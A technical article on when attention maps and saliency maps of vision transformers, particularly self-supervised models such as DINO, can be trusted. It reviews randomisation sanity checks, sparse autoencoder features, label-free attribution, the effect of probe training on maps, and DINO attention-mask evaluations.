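# When learned features can be trusted for attention and saliency explanations

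## Learned features, attention maps and saliency maps

Attention maps and saliency maps are coloured overlays that people use to explain what a neural network did with an image. Warm colours are meant to show which parts of the image mattered to the result. A doctor may get such an overlay with the automatic reading of a scan, and an engineer may draw one to find out why a classifier confuses two species of bird. An attention map displays numbers that the network computes while producing its answer. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, requires a separate calculation that scores how much each pixel or region matters to one chosen output.

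Attention maps and saliency maps both depend on the network's learned features. A network converts an image into vectors (long lists of numbers), and a feature is a property of the image that those vectors represent, such as an edge, fur, or the presence of a wheel. A feature can be an accident of one training run, or it can be present in the vectors without influencing the output. In either case, a crisp map over a sensible part of the image may still give a wrong explanation. The problem is greatest for self-supervised vision models such as DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, which learn from images without labels, because no list of categories determines in advance what they represent.

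### How a vision transformer processes an image

All of these models are usually vision transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible.

The network first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 squares gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector. The network then adds a learned position vector to record where in the image the patch came from, and the result is called a patch token. The network also puts one extra vector, the [CLS] token (for "class"), in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token has no place in the image and starts out identical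 for every image, so anything it contains about a particular image at the end must have come from the patches.

These 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers (12 in the base model). Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information across tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The model uses the final [CLS] vector as a summary of the whole image.

In the attention step the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for every token. The weight that token i places on token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

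Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponentials and the division together are the softmax, which makes all weights positive and each token's weights add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that large dot products would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. Token i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, the weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and the result is AV. A layer runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model has 12 heads per layer.

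An attention map is one row of A. To draw it, one picks a layer and a head, takes the 197 weights in the [CLS] row, drops the weight that [CLS] places on itself, arranges the other 196 in the 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, includes maps drawn this way from the last layer, one per head. They are much finer because they use 8 × 8 pixel patches and larger images, which gives 3,600 patches. *DINO-MX* (Gokmen and Bumgardner, 2025) presents a training framework for medical and other images that uses attention to locate objects without a separate detector.

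Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", but the formula gives some reasons to interpret attention weights with care. A patch with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. By the last layer, a patch token also contains information from all over the image, so the weight on patch 57 is not simply a weight on the pixels under patch 57. The calculation also doesn't include the network's output, so if a classifier on top of the network scores 1,000 classes, the attention map is the same for all of them.

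### Saliency methods

A saliency map starts from an output f(x), such as the score for "kingfisher" given an image x, where xᵢ is the value of one pixel in x. Four methods account for much of the literature.

- Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative, Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the output quickly.
- Input times gradient is Sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a purely linear model this is exactly the pixel's share of the score.
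- Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x′, often an all-black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them: Sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt. The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Grad-CAM works on an inner layer, originally of a convolutional network. Each channel k of that layer is a coarse grid of activations Fₖ. The method averages the gradient of f over the grid to get a weight wₖ, and the map is the positive part of Σₖ wₖFₖ.

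Once a network's output score has levelled off near its maximum, its gradient is close to zero, even at pixels that did a lot to raise it. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input, but its results depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, even if it is part of the object being classified, such as a crow.

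A self-supervised model has no class scores, so someone has to supply f, for example by training a classifier on the [CLS] vector or by measuring that vector's similarity to another image's [CLS] vector. The saliency map then explains the model together with that addition.

In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) tested saliency methods with users. The maps helped users expose biases in simple settings but were of little help in complex ones. One of Fel's two hypotheses about the cause is that a map shows where the network found something but not what it found. If the map is red over a kingfisher's head, the network may have responded to the beak, the eye, the orange patch on the cheek, or just a sharp edge against a blurred background. Telling these apart requires examining the network's learned features.

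### Units, directions and subspaces

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single unit, or one coordinate of a layer's vector. Single units often make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has coordinates by storing them along overlapping directions. On this view, a feature is a direction d in the vector space, and the dot product of d with a token's vector measures how strongly the feature is present.

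Some properties, such as the pose of a head, may need more than one direction because they vary in several ways at once. In *Position*, a paper on interpreting language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore define a feature as any subspace of a layer's vector space, with a direction as the one-dimensional case, and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. They also warn that two searches on different data can return different directions from the same subspace, so results that seem to disagree may be partial views of a single feature.

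The standard tool for finding a known property in a network's features is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's vectors for labelled images. If the probe classifies new images correctly, the property is linearly decodable from that layer. The same procedure is used to benchmark whole models. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Caron and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy with a linear classifier on frozen DINO features. But the probe is trained separately from the network. As Joshi and colleagues stress, its success establishes a correlation and leaves open whether the network's own later computation uses the property. They reviewed 186 claims about the internals of models in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method had established.

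A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply it to the patch vectors of vision models. For a patch vector e of length p, the SAE computes

z = σ(W(e − b) + c) and ê = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

where W, b, c and the directions dₖ are learned, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The code z has m entries, with m usually much larger than p, and training pushes most of them to zero. In the classic version it does so by minimising ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code; other versions keep only the K largest entries. Each dₖ then counts as a feature, and zₖ is its strength in that patch. Plotting one zₖ over all the patches gives yet another heat map, this time for a single feature.

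Several sparse dictionaries can reach almost the same value of that loss, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so the one a researcher gets may depend on the random start. A low loss also does not make the directions meaningful. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 and two other vision models, then had a language model describe features in words and predict from each description where the feature would be active. The quality of those predictions did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, which also did not correlate with one another.

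### What self-supervised models learn from

The features a model learns depend on what its training rewards. A self-supervised model learns from a task built from the images themselves, and these tasks fall into two families.

One family compares whole images. In contrastive learning, the program makes two views of each picture by random cropping and recolouring. It trains the network to give them similar vectors rᵢ and rⱼ, while keeping the vectors of other pictures apart. The usual loss for such a pair, in the form that Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, gives, is

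−log( exp(sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(rᵢ, rₖ)/τ) )

with sim the cosine similarity and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. The sum over other images is there to prevent collapse, the trivial solution in which every picture gets the same vector.

DINO does without the comparison to other images. It trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" with the same architecture, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's own. From each image the program takes two large crops and several small ones. The student processes all of them, the teacher only the large ones. Each network turns its [CLS] vector into a probability distribution over K entries which have no assigned meaning, and the student minimises the cross-entropy

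−Σₖ Pₜ(x)ₖ log Pₛ(x′)ₖ

for every pair of different crops x and x′. To prevent collapse, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one entry from dominating, and sharpens them, which stops them from going flat. Caron and colleagues found that training collapses if either step is missing.

This image-level loss acts on one summary vector per image and has no term for patches, positions or objects. The patch tokens improve only insofar as they help the [CLS] token. The model can lower the loss by encoding whatever the crops of one photograph have in common, whether that is the bird or the colour of the river behind it.

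The other family trains the network to predict hidden parts of an image, which gives a patch-level loss. In an early version, Dosovitskiy and colleagues corrupted half of the patch embeddings and trained the network to predict each patch's average colour from 512 options. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides three quarters of the patches and trains the network, with a small decoder attached, to fill in the missing pixels. iBOT uses a more abstract target. It hides patches from the student only and trains the student to predict the teacher's output for them, while keeping DINO's loss on the [CLS] token. Scardecchia observes that reconstruction methods tend to produce features closer to raw appearance and usually need further training on labelled data to compete with methods like DINO.

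DINOv2 combines DINO's image-level loss with iBOT's patch-level loss and trains on 142 million selected images. DINOv3 combines the same losses at a larger scale. Patch features had deteriorated over long training runs, so DINOv3 adds a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier state of the network.

### From the objective to the map

An explanation by heat map therefore depends on three steps. The training objective shapes the features, the model computes its output from those features, and the map is supposed to show what the output depends on. For example, suppose a DINO model with a linear classifier on top is given a photograph of a kingfisher on a branch over a river. It outputs "kingfisher", and a map of the image is red over the head and beak. A reader would naturally conclude that the model has learned to recognise kingfishers by their beaks.

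A model's training objective may not be the reason it represents beaks. It may do so only because the training photographs showed birds' heads centred and in focus, or because of lucky starting weights. A reader who credits DINO's training method for the feature will expect to find it in another DINO model, trained on other pictures or from another seed, and it may not be there.

A classifier can learn a real feature without using it to produce its output. For example, a probe may detect a beak feature and an attention head may attend to the beak, while the classifier's score for "kingfisher" depends on the blue-green water in most kingfisher photographs. Deleting the beak feature would then leave the score unchanged. The problem becomes apparent when the classifier mistakes a stuffed kingfisher in a museum case for another bird.

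The last link is the map itself. Here the classifier does rely on the beak, and the saliency method colours the branch. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a fault of this kind. They added a constant to the input data in such a way that the shift had no effect on the model, and a number of saliency methods nonetheless changed their attributions. Someone looking at such a map might throw out a sound classifier. (Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights and check whether the map changes, are another way to catch a bad method.)

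### Three requirements on the features

A good saliency method fixes only the last step in the explanation. The other steps require the features themselves to meet certain conditions, three of which come up repeatedly.

Seed consistency means that a feature or map recurs when training is repeated with a different seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Checking for it guards against mistaking an accident of one run for a result of the data and the objective. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) treats it as known that attribution maps can vary between seeds. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), randomness enters both in training the vision model and in training the SAE on its vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* addresses the randomness from SAE training, estimating for each feature the probability that a similar one appears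 in an independently trained SAE.

Shift stability concerns how a feature or map responds to changes in the input. The feature or map should stay the same when a change is irrelevant to the model's result, and it should change when the basis for that result changes. Kindermans and colleagues propose a similar requirement called "input invariance", under which a saliency method should mirror the model's sensitivity to a transformation of the input. For features, the main danger is a label that fits only the data used to choose it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model whose training texts contain only male doctors. A neuron in that model could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and sentences like those in the training texts cannot show which. Showing that the neuron drives the output would not settle the question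 either. The forum post *When should we trust a latent representation* argues that a representation can be causal and still have the wrong label.

The remaining requirement is that the feature be causally tied to both the model's output and its training objective. Removing or replacing the feature should change the output, which guards against properties that can be decoded from the model but that it doesn't use. Changing the objective should change the feature, which guards against crediting the objective with something that came from the architecture or the choice of images. Testing this second link requires training at least one more model, which is much more work than editing a trained one. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that a change in training can affect saliency maps, with mixed results. Training on adversarially altered images made the maps sparser and more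 stable under input noise, but it could also make them less stable relative to the model's output.

Meeting one requirement does not imply meeting another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) has a clear case from speech, in a model that detects faked voice recordings and has an attention map over the 13 layers of a pretrained speech network. The average map hardly moved when the researchers resampled the test recordings 200 times. On one of the two tasks, the layers with more attention were also the ones whose removal raised the error rate most. On the other task the correlation was −0.28 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That map was sharp and reproducible, and it carried no information about what the classifier depended on. (Resampling recordings is a milder test than retraining from a new seed, so the map's reproducibility is itself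 only partly established.)

The requirements come from separate lines of research on the reproducibility of SAEs, the robustness of saliency methods, and the effects of intervening inside networks, many of them language models. Lee and colleagues come closest to stating the requirements together. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they treat both agreement across runs and robustness to perturbation as reproducibility. In their summary table, attention fails all three criteria. They do not require a link to the training objective, although that link is important for self-supervised models, where the objective is often the subject of the claim. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also propose joint criteria, but for explanation methods. They want each method to be consistent with itself across related cases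 and different methods to agree, but they concede that methods can agree and all be wrong.

There is some disagreement over which requirement comes first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) ranks agreement between training runs first, and the blog post *Understanding Language Models 2* calls a stable set of features the prerequisite for any interpretable causal structure. This priority seems right for general claims such as "DINO learns object parts", which cover every model the method would produce. It is less obviously right for someone checking one classifier in one hospital, because a feature that drives that classifier's output matters there whether or not a second training run would have produced it.

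## Whether a map reflects the learned features

The features' consistency across seeds, stability under shift and causal ties matter to the reader of a map only if the map depends on those features, and some maps hardly do. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without any training or model. On a photograph of a kingfisher, it outlines the bird and the branch, and someone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird could easily mistake that outline for an explanation.

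### The two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing whether a map reflects what a network has learned by destroying what it learned and drawing the map again. In their parameter test, they drew a map for a trained network, then randomised the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, and redrew the map for the same image. They continued down the network, randomising each layer in turn and redrawing the map, until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

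They ran the test on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. Their measures of similarity included the rank correlation of the pixel scores, calculated with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch using their means, variances and covariance.

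In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on correct labels, it cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change at any stage of the parameter test. This method computes the gradient of the class score but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, the step in a network that replaces negative activations with zero. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did not change either. In the label test, the guided maps looked different but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence,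 even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

With Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute values of the maps still had a rank correlation with those of the originals. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Randomization had changed which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, but a viewer would have seen the same bird in an ordinary one-colour overlay because it doesn't show the signs.

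### Why a saliency map can resemble an edge detector

Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random noise. The effect is strongest on images like MNIST digits, where the background is exactly zero. Integrated Gradients has the same problem because it multiplies by the pixel's difference from a baseline.

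Convolution adds another cause, which Adebayo and colleagues worked out for a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image x, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. So the gradient depends only on nine on/off values around the pixel. Over a smooth stretch of water these values are the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. At the outline of a wing they switch, and the outline appears in the map. Random filter weights produce it as well as learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks but did not prove it.

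Guided Backpropagation goes further in this direction. Maps for different classes differ largely because positive and negative gradients cancel differently as they propagate backward, and Guided Backpropagation discards the negative ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input image. That would explain why its maps are sharp and why they depend so little on the weights.

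### Objections to the tests

A trained network and a random one can also produce similar maps because the correct explanation is similar for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST picture. A trained network should rely on it and a random network has little else to respond to, so even a perfect method might give similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have a milder form of the problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses.

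Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one responds to. In one, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair using only the espresso's group of classes. They fine-tuned a network on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning covered both pictures. The method can thus respond to what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and it is of little help to someone using the method on ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network give the same map for such a photograph, the map carries no information about the training, whatever the reason for the match.

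In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. For the first, they blurred the regions that each method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The order was roughly reversed in the parameter test.

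Part of the explanation is that noise does well in the parameter test. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If one map is noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks do resemble noise. A method can therefore earn a good score by being noisy, and the score alone cannot separate noise from a real response to the weights.

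Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Binder and colleagues write the model as g(φ(x)), with intact lower layers φ and random upper layers g. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no g can, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations. Binder and colleagues prove that random weights give the weaker group the larger summed contribution with a probability of at most about 3%. Architectures with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, retain even more of their behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map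 that barely changed was correct.

They do not dispute that a map should respond to the model's parameters. They advise using the test to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. That seems right, though they acknowledge that their own measure relies on blurring regions, which produces images unlike anything the network saw in training.

### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned these criticisms into two new versions of the parameter test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the bottom layer up, so that no learned features survive underneath. The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and drops the similarity measure. It sorts the pixel scores of a map e into bins, computes the entropy ξ(e) of the resulting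 histogram, and reports the relative rise

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where ê is the map for the random network. A faithful map should lose its structure, so q should be positive.

Smoothing worsened the gradient methods' results, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for a small part of the disagreement between methods.

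The repaired versions also have problems. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original, smooth and efficient tests to Grad-CAM on three convolutional networks at different levels of accuracy, and all the values were at or near zero. By Hedström and colleagues' definitions, zero is a very good result in the original and smooth versions because it means that the maps before and after randomisation are unrelated. In the efficient version, it means that randomising the network made the map no more complex. The researchers concluded that these measures do not suit Grad-CAM.

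### A test from 2026: SEAMS

SEAMS is a saliency method that looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve a chosen output. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. They keep the pixels with high values and fill the rest of the image with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted one. An optimiser then adjusts the mask over 2,000 steps to minimise

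‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λα

where g is the output to preserve, x is the original image, x̃ is the composite after small random changes such as cropping, and α is the mask's budget, which limits how much of the image it can keep.

Because the resulting masks can look like edge maps, Trędowicz and colleagues ran a parameter test. They replaced every weight in the network with a new random value and repeated the whole search on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows how closely the two sets of masks agree, alongside two other comparisons they report. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

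| Masks compared | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trained network, new random start for the mask search | 0.83–0.87 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Two trained networks of different architecture | 0.27–0.33 | 0.28–0.41 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Trained network and fully randomised network | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

SEAMS passes: destroying the weights changes the masks far more than repeating the search does. An IoU of 0.04 is also about what two unrelated masks would reach by chance if each covered 8% of the image, which is near the upper end of the sizes that Trędowicz and colleagues report for a small vision transformer. The correlation is harder to read. A trained and a random network agree about as well, by that measure, as a trained vision transformer and a trained convolutional network do. The rows come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough,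 but it suggests that a correlation near 0.3 may come largely from the image itself. (How far maps differ between networks trained from different seeds is a separate question.)

### Explaining a model that has no class scores

All these tests require an output to explain, but a self-supervised model produces only a vector h(x) for each image. Label-free attribution compares this vector with a reference to get a single number, then applies an ordinary saliency method to that number.

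Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use the image as its own reference. They hold h(x) fixed and explain the dot product

f(x̃) = h(x)·h(x̃)

as a function of x̃, evaluated at x̃ = x. A pixel scores highly if it contributes to the parts of the vector that are large for this image. The dot product is important here. Cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when an image is compared with itself, so its gradient at that point is zero and a gradient map would be blank.

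RELAX, by Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), can use cosine similarity because it needs no gradient. It hides random parts of the image many times, measures how similar each masked image's vector is to the original's, and gives each pixel the average similarity over the masks that left it visible.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, replace the single reference with two sets of images. The corpus C contains examples of what the user wants to ask about, and the foil set F contains examples to contrast it with. The number to explain is

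f(x̃) = (1/|C|) Σ_c cos(h(x̃), h(c)) − (1/|F|) Σ_v cos(h(x̃), h(v))

with c running over the corpus and v over the foil set. Subtracting the foil term removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as a general similarity among all photographs.

The choice of reference determines which features the map highlights. When the photograph of the kingfisher over its river is its own reference, both bird and water can score highly, because both contribute to the vector. A corpus of kingfishers on plain backgrounds should highlight the bird, and a corpus of empty rivers should highlight the water. If the corpus is kingfishers and the foil set is other river birds, the water should drop out and the features that distinguish a kingfisher from a heron should remain. All of these maps could be faithful to the same frozen network. A label-free map shown without its reference is therefore incomplete,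 like a saliency map shown without its class.

SEAMS doesn't need a reference when it preserves the whole vector, and Trędowicz and colleagues ran it this way on a DINOv2 model with the same loss and settings. They also compared targets on a small vision transformer, using ten images. Preserving one class probability took a mask budget of about 2%, preserving all the patch tokens 6%, and preserving the [CLS] vector 9%. The masks also fell on different regions. These percentages are a loose guide to how much of the image each output draws on, because they depend partly on the difference in scale between the squared error of a single probability and that of a long vector.

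Randomisation tests can also be applied to label-free maps. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the parameter test on a method that explains how far apart two items lie in a model's vector space. The structure in the map vanished after the first layer was randomised, whether randomisation began at the top or the bottom. *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates the uncertainty of label-free maps, applied the efficient version of this test to its uncertainty estimates.

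### How a classifier's weights can change the map but not the predictions

The more common way to get an output from a self-supervised model is to train a linear probe on its frozen vectors. The probe has one weight vector w_c per class and computes the score s_c = w_c·h(x), which softmax turns into a probability:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding the same vector Δ to every class's weights changes each score to s_c + Δ·h(x). The extra term varies from image to image, but for any one image it is the same for all classes, so exp(Δ·h(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. The new probe therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the old one for every possible image, and the same cross-entropy loss, −log p_c for the correct class.

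Adding the same vector Δ to every class's weights w_c does change the map for a class score. If J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the pixels, the gradient of s_c goes from Jᵀw_c to Jᵀw_c + JᵀΔ. The added term JᵀΔ is the same for every class, and Δ can be any vector. Setting Δ = −w_c for "kingfisher" makes the kingfisher score zero on every image and its gradient map blank, while the probe still recognises kingfishers as well as before.

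Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, show this with two probes equivalent in this sense. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid, drew the LRP map for one class (bighorn sheep), and measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside the bighorn's cell. The share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

Cross-entropy training does not favor either of them. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − t_c)h(x), where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. These gradients sum to zero over all the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the weight vectors. The part that the classes share keeps its random initial value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, changes it.

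Two methods avoid this problem. The first is to explain the difference between two class scores, in which Δ cancels. Much like a foil set, this answers a contrastive question (why kingfisher and not heron?). The second is to train the probe with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and passes its score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a probability. Adding a constant to all the scores then changes the probabilities, and the loss penalises evidence for absent classes.

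### The *How to Probe* experiments

Gairola and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They froze networks pre-trained in several ways, trained one linear probe with each loss on the same ImageNet features, and scored the maps on image grids. The pre-training methods included CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions, and three self-supervised methods: DINO, the contrastive method MoCo v2, and BYOL, which trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy. The team used both ordinary networks and B-cos networks, whose layers scale each output by how well the input aligns with the weights, so that one can read a map directly from the network's computation.

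The figures below are for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They give the percentage of positive attribution that fell in the correct cell, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss first and binary cross-entropy second.

| Pre-training | Ordinary network, LRP maps | B-cos network, built-in maps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 → 92 | 43 → 80 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 → 80 | 48 → 81 |
| BYOL | 48 → 66 | 43 → 71 |
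| CLIP | 19 → 51 | not given |
| Supervised | 9 → 32 | 15 → 87 |

Accuracy barely changed; for the ordinary DINO network, it fell from 71.2% to 70.6%. The maps changed this much even though the frozen network was the same and only one linear layer differed.

Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the probe is trained affects the maps more than how the network is pre-trained. The table supports a weaker version of this claim, because pre-training still makes a large difference. With binary cross-entropy and LRP, the self-supervised networks range from 66% to 92%. The ranking of pre-training methods also depends on the explanation method, with supervised training last under LRP and first under B-cos maps.

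The shift in the weights is a proposed explanation for the poor maps under ordinary cross-entropy. The two equivalent probes prove that a shift can make maps this poor, but not that it did so in the trained probes, since binary cross-entropy also changes which evidence the probe learns to use.

The gains also depended on the attribution method. Integrated Gradients and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered images) improved along with LRP. Input times gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks. Gairola and colleagues ran a test in which they deleted the least important pixels first and measured how well the prediction held up. On ordinary networks, only LRP improved consistently in this test.

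The type of probe also affected the maps. Self-supervised training does not require a network's features to be linearly separable by ImageNet class, and a probe with more layers can extract more class-specific information from them. Replacing the linear probe with three B-cos layers raised accuracy on DINO features from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. The grid score rose from 69% to 83% for MoCo v2, but only from 83% to 85% for BYOL. Conventional layers also improved accuracy but lowered the grid score in several cases, so a more accurate classifier on the same features can have a less specific map.

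On vision transformers, the effect was smaller for most methods. The score for CGW1, which combines attention weights with relevance scores, rose from 31% to 43% on DINO and from 34% to 50% on a supervised model. On single photographs, scored by the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box, CGW1 on DINO gained 1.5 percentage points for the smallest objects and 0.2 over all sizes. The fault is much milder in pictures of one object than in the grid, which shows several classes in one picture.

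Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together, gained 4.8 points on the DINO grid. This is odd because, by this description, rollout uses nothing from the probe, and the frozen network's attention is the same under both losses, so the probe's weights cannot have changed the map. The gain may come from a class-dependent step in the implementation or from a difference in the images scored. A map made only from attention weights is unaffected by the arbitrary shift in a classifier's weights, though whether attention explains an output at all is a separate dispute.

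## What the attention maps of self-supervised vision transformers show

The DINO attention maps that Caron and colleagues published in 2021 made self-supervised vision transformers the favoured case for interpreting attention. In many photographs, the [CLS] attention in DINO's last layer outlined the main object, although the model was trained without labels or outlines. Different heads covered different objects or parts, including small ones such as a flag. In cluttered scenes, the attention of a supervised transformer of the same size was more scattered.

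DINO's loss acts on the [CLS] token, which receives information about the image only through attention. The token's attention map therefore seems to show which parts of the image its summary came from. The map is also easy to produce, because it doesn't require choosing a class, a reference image or a probe.

### DINO's masks and what they measure

To measure how well attention matches objects, Caron and colleagues turned each map into a mask. They kept the patches with the most attention until these held 60% of the total, and compared the result with the true outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with annotated objects. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity, which is another name for IoU. Using the best head of each model, a small transformer with 16 × 16 pixel patches scored 45.9% when trained with DINO and 27.3% when trained on labels. With random weights, it scored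 22.0%. (The paper's appendix repeats these figures but puts the threshold at 80%, so one of the two thresholds is presumably a slip.)

The random network is a useful baseline because objects in such photographs are often large and near the centre, so even a mask that has little to do with the image will cover part of them. The supervised model scored only about five points higher than this untrained network. Smaller patches made the maps look sharper but did not raise the overlap. DINO scored 44.7% with 8 × 8 patches.

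Other self-supervised methods did just as well. The overlap was 46.3% for MoCo v2, 47.8% for BYOL, and 46.8% for SwAV, which trains a network to assign views of an image to the same cluster. DINO without its small crops still scored 45.1%. The overlap depended little on how well a model recognises objects. The supervised transformer classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than DINO (79.8% against 77.0%), and BYOL's features were several points less accurate than DINO's.

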